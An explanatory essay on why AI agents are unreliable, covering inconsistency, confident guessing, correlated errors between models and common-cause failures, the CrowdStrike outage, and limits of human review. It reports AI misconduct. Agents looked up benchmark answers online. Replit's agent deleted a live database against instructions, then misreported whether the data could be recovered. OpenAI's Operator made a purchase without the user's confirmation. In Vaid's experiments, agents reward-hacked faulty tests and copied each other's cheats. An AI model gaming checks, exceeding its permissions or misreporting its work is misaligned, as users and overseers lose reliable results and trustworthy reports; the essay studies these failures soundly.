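People expect two requests with the same meaning to get the same response. But a language model calculates its response from the exact words, and training doesn't guarantee that two wordings lead to the same result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They had a model reword each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning, then compared the agents' success rates on the original and reworded tasks. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, the least affected of 15 agents kept 96% of its accuracy and the most affected kept 76%.

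Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. The researchers found this counterintuitive, since a failed connection looks like a more serious problem than a paraphrase. Rewording hurt performance more on open-ended research than on customer service, probably because an agent that misreads a research question can run an entirely different search.

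An agent can also behave differently when nothing in the request has changed. Developers can often turn off the randomness in a language model's choice of words, but some variation remains, partly because computers round numbers. A computer that kept only three digits would work out 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, but as 101 if it added the small numbers first. The order of additions inside a model can depend on how busy the server is. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

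On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of this kind of variation. It asks easy questions, such as school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles, many times over. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4% of the groups of easy questions. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

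The best model therefore failed at least once on about one group in thirteen, but its error rate per answer was much lower. If each group had contained ten independent attempts (an invented number), each with about a 0.8% chance of error, the result would have been the same. Someone who tried each question once would probably conclude that the model had mastered them.

### Confident guesses

A model can produce a fluent answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. Common scoring methods make this worse. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

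The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its AA-Omniscience test asks difficult factual questions. The "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 4%.

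A rate of 59% means that the model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and declines to answer the rest. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, gives 236 wrong answers and declines 164 times, so 28% of its answers are wrong, not 59%. The second, with a rate of 4%, gives 16 wrong answers, or 2.6% of its answers. Both have learned the same number of facts, but a user has much more reason to double-check the first.

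Models that give more correct answers don't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, despite its high guessing rate. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that an earlier OpenAI model gave both more correct answers and more wrong answers than its peers. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's models have improved in this respect, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026. The test covers only facts stored in the model, so a product that looks facts up may do better.

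Wrong answers can do harm when people have no reason to doubt them. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

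### Meeting the letter of a goal

Developers can train or test a system only on something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. The system may then score well in a way that defeats the developers' purpose.

This happened in the Princeton study itself. One of its two benchmarks, GAIA, tests whether an agent can answer questions by browsing the web and working with files. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers and looked them up. The researchers had also left the answers in a folder that the agent could open, and some file paths revealed which benchmark it was taking. For the final version of the study, they removed the answers, hid the benchmark's name and blocked the main websites that hosted the benchmark.

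The scoring rule counted an answer copied from such a website as correct, so the score would have been a poor guide to how the agent would handle a new question with no published answer. Developers can close a loophole once they know about it, but a rule that rewards only the final answer leaves any remaining loopholes open.

### The deleted database

Some surprises have no single obvious cause. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make changes. According to *build for reliability*, an essay on the gap between capable models and reliable products, the agent then gave false information about whether the data could be recovered.

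An engineer would have recognised accidental deletion as a hazard, but it was surprising that the agent deleted the database despite the instruction. An instruction to a language model is input that makes some actions less likely but not impossible. A conventional program without the necessary permission could not have deleted the database, whatever anyone typed.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the right tests could have revealed the risk beforehand. Testers could have measured how much harm the agent did when it failed, and checked whether it still obeyed a ban on deletion after they reworded the task. That argument is easier to make in hindsight, because the testers would also have had to give the agent a task in which deleting data seemed useful.

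### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a success rate leaves out much of what matters to someone who relies on an agent. They borrow four questions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether people can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm it does when it fails.

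The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked on 165 GAIA questions and on 26 airline customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, from a benchmark called τ-bench. The study excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in them.

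Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changes to data formats and tool names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They calculated twelve scores, where 1 is best. The last column gives the range across all 15 agents in Princeton's tracker.

| Dimension | Score | What it measures | Range |
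|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs follow the same sequence | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs need similar time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
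| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats and tool names change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy kept when the instructions change wording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
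| Predictability | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the result of each task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in four of five runs scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes score 0.04, while five successes or none score 1. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

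Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore have very different scores. Suppose one agent solves the same 80 of 100 tasks every time, and the other solves each of the 100 tasks in four runs out of five. Both are right 80% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

With only five runs, an inconsistent agent looks somewhat more consistent than it is. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss should score zero, but four or five of its five runs would sometimes end the same way, and its score would average 0.2. The formula still improves on the one in an earlier version of the paper, which mistakenly gave a task zero unless all its runs ended the same way.

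The researchers calculated an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. They reported safety separately so that good average behaviour could not hide rare but serious harm.

### What improved in 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy had risen steadily. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

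Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved in customer service but stayed about the same or got worse on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency remained weak because agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but carry them out in a different order.

Calibration can improve without making an agent's failures easier to spot. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

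The overall gain in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. In the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and had a reliability score of 0.69. The most accurate succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.85. It closed about three quarters of the gap between the weaker agent and a perfect score on accuracy, and about half on reliability. Reliability still lags, but by less than the raw gains of 63 percentage points and 0.16 suggest.

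The study also has a narrow base. It used 26 airline tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might have given different results. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether agents had broken rules and how much harm they had done, and may have made mistakes. The researchers set randomness to zero where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

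No comparable study covers the models released since. Humanity's First Exam suggests that inconsistency persists in GPT-6.2 Astra, even on easy questions. But it doesn't show whether that model is more consistent than GPT-5.5, because it uses different tasks and a different scoring rule.

### Does greater capability bring greater predictability?

More capable agents are easier to predict in some respects. In Princeton's tracker, the most accurate agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, compared with a third for the least accurate. The six most accurate of the 15 agents were also the only ones to beat a Brier score of 0.75, which an agent could get just by reporting 50% confidence on every task.

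Part of this improvement is arithmetic, however, because an agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent succeeded 80% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.81, so its stated confidence added almost nothing to the score. Its discrimination score was 0.54, barely better than chance. Another agent succeeded only 74.6% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.84 and a discrimination score of 0.75, so its stated confidence was a better guide to which results to check.

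The evidence on consistency is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But the tracker's four most accurate agents had the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent came fifth because it failed so regularly. The most accurate agent's actions were harder to predict than its results, since it had the second-lowest score for performing its actions in the same order.

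Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but reply that no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks, and that developers keep giving better models harder work. Their reply is convincing for agents in general, but weaker for a narrow job that stays the same, where a better model may come close enough to perfection.

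Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors become more or less consistent as models improve. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a bias of 10 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 half the time has no bias and a variance of 100. The average squared error is 100 in both cases, but only the first model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of this error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

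Researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

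In a comparison of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

Inconsistent error can become a larger share of a model's total error even as its amount falls. Suppose a small model's error is 20 units, half of it from variance, and a larger model's is 5 units, of which 4 come from variance. The share from variance rises from 50% to 80%, while the amount falls from 10 units to 4. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly objects that the share can be high when both kinds of error are tiny, and that a rock would count as extremely coherent by this measure. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

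Hägele and colleagues predict more broadly that failures of advanced AI will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from models that are no longer current and from tasks with a clear right answer. They also warn that if developers train a model on a badly chosen goal, consistent errors could dominate as it becomes more capable.

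A mistake that a model makes every time will show up the first time a tester asks the right question, but one that it makes in a tenth of attempts has a 90% chance of escaping a single test. Averaging several attempts can reduce these inconsistent errors. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers the researchers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for answers to a question, but an agent that has sent a payment or deleted a file usually can't try again.

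A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but its designers have more possible actions to consider. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of three steps has 125 possible sequences, while one with 50 actions and ten steps has almost 10¹⁷. These numbers greatly exaggerate the difficulty, because most of the sequences are pointless and a good agent will avoid them. People can also predict a result without predicting the steps, as when a taxi passenger expects to reach the airport without knowing the route.

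The steps an agent takes matter when some of them can do harm. An agent that can only recommend groceries can't spend its user's money, but OpenAI's Operator, which could use websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Greater skill can also make new actions possible with the same tools. Princeton researchers blocked websites that hosted answers to the GAIA benchmark, which would have been unnecessary if agents weren't skilled enough to find them.

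## When the same error occurs in many places at once

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use copies of the same system, and each copy fails on one day in 1,000 on average. If the failures are scattered, about one hospital a day loses the system and can send urgent patients to its neighbours. If all the copies fail on the same day, every hospital works normally on the other 999 days, but on that day no hospital can send urgent patients to a neighbour with a working system. The average failure rate is the same in both cases.

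Simultaneous failures do more harm than scattered ones when people depend on a spare, a neighbour or a repair crew, because the spare may fail too and the crew can't be everywhere. If each failure harms one patient whom nobody could have helped, the total harm is the same either way.

### Two channels with a shared cause

A common-cause failure occurs when several components or copies fail together for the same reason. Suppose a chemical plant has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop the plant. Each fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands.

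The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures, β, comes from causes that disable both. If p is a channel's failure rate and β is 5%, then

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

The two channels now fail together once in 200,000 demands, about 500 times as often as if they were independent. Almost all of these joint failures have a shared cause, so adding a third channel hardly helps if the same causes would disable it too. Even if only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause, the channels would fail together twice as often as independent ones.

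Engineers can reduce β by buying the channels from different makers and giving them separate rooms and power supplies. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the development of methods to estimate such failures, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975. Aviation rules go further by requiring that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

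If both channels run the same program on the same inputs, β is 100% for mistakes in the program. An obvious remedy is to write the program more than once.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. A computer runs the versions side by side and uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

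Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a trusted program.

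Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistake. Four, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Other programs failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them.

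Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and classroom programmers, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had not reported whether their programs failed on the same inputs, which is what matters. The critics' programmers had also worked from a specification that prescribed much of the design, which left less room for the versions to differ. The strongest point in the reply is that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 versions developed by a method close to the critics'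 own and also found that they did not fail independently.

Several versions were still much better than one. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of tests on average and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about a 17-fold improvement. In the NASA experiment, the improvement was about 30-fold. If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, their improvement would have been several hundredfold. Both experiments used student programmers, and neither shows how large the benefit would be for other software.

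Engineers cannot easily measure how often different versions of a program fail together when the system must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that three versions can meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours only if every pair fails together less often than that. Showing this by testing would take as long as testing a single program against the same limit.

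### Different language models, similar mistakes

Cost used to be a major objection to N-version programming, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the technique again. Companies also use one model to check another. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

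*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer attracts people too.

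Voting among models can work poorly when they make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

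Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, perhaps partly by guessing. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions without the options, every model was wrong on ten of them. These counts are small, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

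The same problem weakens a check by a second model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both models accept a false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, so the checker misses 5% of the first model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 2.9% of false claims, and the checker misses about 29% of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.26, the checker misses about 22%.

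Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found by reading the internal activity of 15 open models. The higher one is for models from the same family, and the lower one is for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%), and a second way of reading the models reversed which was higher. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing an accurate checker therefore matters more than choosing one from a different company.

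Choosing models for diversity can still help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five models whose answers to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. Majority votes in these groups were wrong about a tenth less often than in other equally capable groups.

When two models disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a good reason to have a person check. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. Running the code or looking up the law may provide more information than asking a tenth model.

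### One faulty file, millions of crashes

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's program on these computers, called a sensor, uses such files to recognise new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the sensor expected 20 input fields but the update provided 21. The sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

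The fault had been there for months. In February, CrowdStrike had released the feature that used these files, and earlier updates had worked. The consultancy Sologic explains that CrowdStrike's tests had not covered a file in which the 21st field had to match a specific value.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release of the faulty file at 04:09 UTC. An anonymous account, *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, reports that the company sent out a corrected file at 05:27, but that computers that crashed at every startup could not receive it. Technicians had to start these machines in safe mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems at the same time. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows sensors back online.

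A spare Windows computer with the same sensor was no protection, because it had received the same file. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. An organisation with a mix of operating systems could therefore keep some of its computers running, although maintaining several systems costs more.

### Staged release and the need for speed

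In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group of users first, and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with one computer in 1,000, it would probably have noticed the crashes in time to spare the rest. According to the anonymous account, the company already released new versions of the sensor in stages, but not these files.

Security companies have a reason to hurry, because customers remain exposed to a new attack until the update arrives. Suppose an update would protect ten million computers from an attack that is breaking into ten of them an hour. Testing the update on a small group for six hours first would allow about 60 break-ins. If one update in 10,000 would crash every computer that receives it, the trial would prevent nearly 1,000 crashes on average. The trial is worthwhile unless a break-in does more than about 17 times as much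 harm as a crash. If the attack breaks into 1,000 computers an hour, the delay allows 6,000 break-ins, and the trial is worthwhile only if a break-in does less than a sixth as much harm as a crash.

This calculation underestimates the value of the trial because it treats each crash as equally harmful no matter how many happen at once. The company can also shorten the trial. A ten-minute trial would sacrifice little protection and would still reveal a file that crashes computers as soon as it arrives.

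Staged release works less well against rare or delayed failures. If a change harms one user in 10,000 each day, a one-day trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of producing any cases. Software that mishandles 29 February would pass any trial that did not include that date.

### Failures that spread between AI agents

The CrowdStrike file reached each computer from the same source, but AI agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines this for reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

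Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. A further experiment traced this cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

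Rejecting a cheat did not stop agents from copying it, and the cheat still showed them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents warned that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%.

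The difference between neighbours could arise even if cheating doesn't spread, because identical agents working on the same problem may find the same cheat separately. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case with a similar difficulty, in which agents may have found a message board about cheating only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments that changed only the shared record are better evidence that agents influence each other.

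Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect was also weaker in some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), but fresh agents given only their notes cheated 39% of the time. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

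Still, testing these agents only one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a team. The behaviour takes time to spread, so there is a chance to stop it, but timing matters. A warning in the team's chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label. When the cheat already had an "accepted" label, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid suggests that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

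### Correcting every copy at once

Identical copies also have an advantage over people, because one correction can fix them all. Suppose a misreading of one kind of scan causes ten wrong diagnoses a day across a country, and somebody discovers it after 30 days. If the cause is software and the maker corrects every copy a day later, the total is about 310 wrong diagnoses. If the cause is a habit that doctors learned in training, and hospitals retrain 5% of them each week, the errors take another 20 weeks to disappear and the total is about 1,000.

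A single failure can also reveal a fault in every copy. After the dive on Qantas flight 72, Airbus redesigned the software, whereas a lesson from one surgeon's mistake has to reach other surgeons one by one. This partly offsets the case for using different programs, since a hospital with three of them has three sets of faults to find and correct.

One correction can fix an error in every copy, but someone has to notice the error first, and that may be hard when every copy gives the same wrong result. A hurried correction can also introduce a new fault everywhere, so it needs a staged release too. The correction then has to reach the machines. If Windows computers had automatically gone back to the previous CrowdStrike file after a failed start, technicians would not have had to repair them by hand.

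## How well people catch machine errors

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a machine's errors before they do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. A reviewer does not necessarily catch a fixed share of errors, so making the machine ten times as reliable may not make the final result ten times as reliable.

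Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, so errors get through in 1% of cases. If a new machine is wrong in only 0.1% of cases and the reviewer still catches 80% of the errors, 0.02% get through, a 50-fold improvement. But a reviewer who rarely sees an error may get out of practice and come to trust the machine. If the reviewer now catches only 30% of the errors, 0.07% get through, and the improvement is about 14-fold.

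That is still a large gain, but a smaller improvement in the machine could make the final result worse. When the share of errors a reviewer catches falls from 80% to 30%, the share that gets through rises from 20% to 70%. The machine must therefore cut its errors by a factor of 3.5 to keep the final error rate the same. If the machine were wrong in 2% of cases, errors would get through in 1.4% of cases, more than with the original machine.

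Predicting how often people will catch machine errors in practice is hard, and the FAA considers it infeasible even to assign a probability to pilots' mistakes. But researchers have studied several reasons why catch rates might fall.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

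| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and AI products in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. But a lower error rate might not make radiologists more careful, since they would have less reason to distrust the product.

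A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. The study was small, and its organisers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

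Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model on six written cases. For half of the doctors, researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately. The trial did not include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. People also defer to other people. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount.

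### Loss of vigilance when errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that searchers missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) reports that radiologists missed more of the same cancers when 1% of cases had cancer than when 50% did. The conditions also differed in other ways, as the radiologists thought they were reading real patients' mammograms in the 1% condition but knew they were in an experiment in the 50% condition. The researchers argue that this should have made the radiologists more careful in the 1% condition, yet they missed more.

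This loss of vigilance is partly a sensible response to how rare errors are. If 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer needs stronger evidence to suspect a particular output than if 1 in 20 is wrong. Demanding stronger evidence avoids false alarms but lets more errors through.

A more reliable machine gives its reviewer fewer errors to find, so the same effect should reduce the share of errors the reviewer catches. But these experiments concern rare objects in images, so they are not a basis for estimating how far the catch rate would fall for errors in, say, legal advice.

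### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer does the work may become worse at judging it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

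The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the lower detection rate. Over the same period, the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that a heavier workload or tiredness could explain the drop.

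Another result in the study fits that explanation. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than before the AI was introduced. Something that affected every day, such as workload or a change in patients, would produce this pattern, but so would a loss of skill that outweighed the AI's help. The difference was also too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

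Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in a Norwegian trial. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

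Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The researchers also counted only larger growths, so they would have missed a decline in finding small ones. Their trial also cannot rule out a substantial loss, because the lower end of the confidence interval for experienced doctors corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%.

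### Too little time or information

A skilled and attentive reviewer can still miss a hard-to-see error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. In two others, the checks exposed the defect, and in the last two, the code was correct. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

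Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at least 4 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

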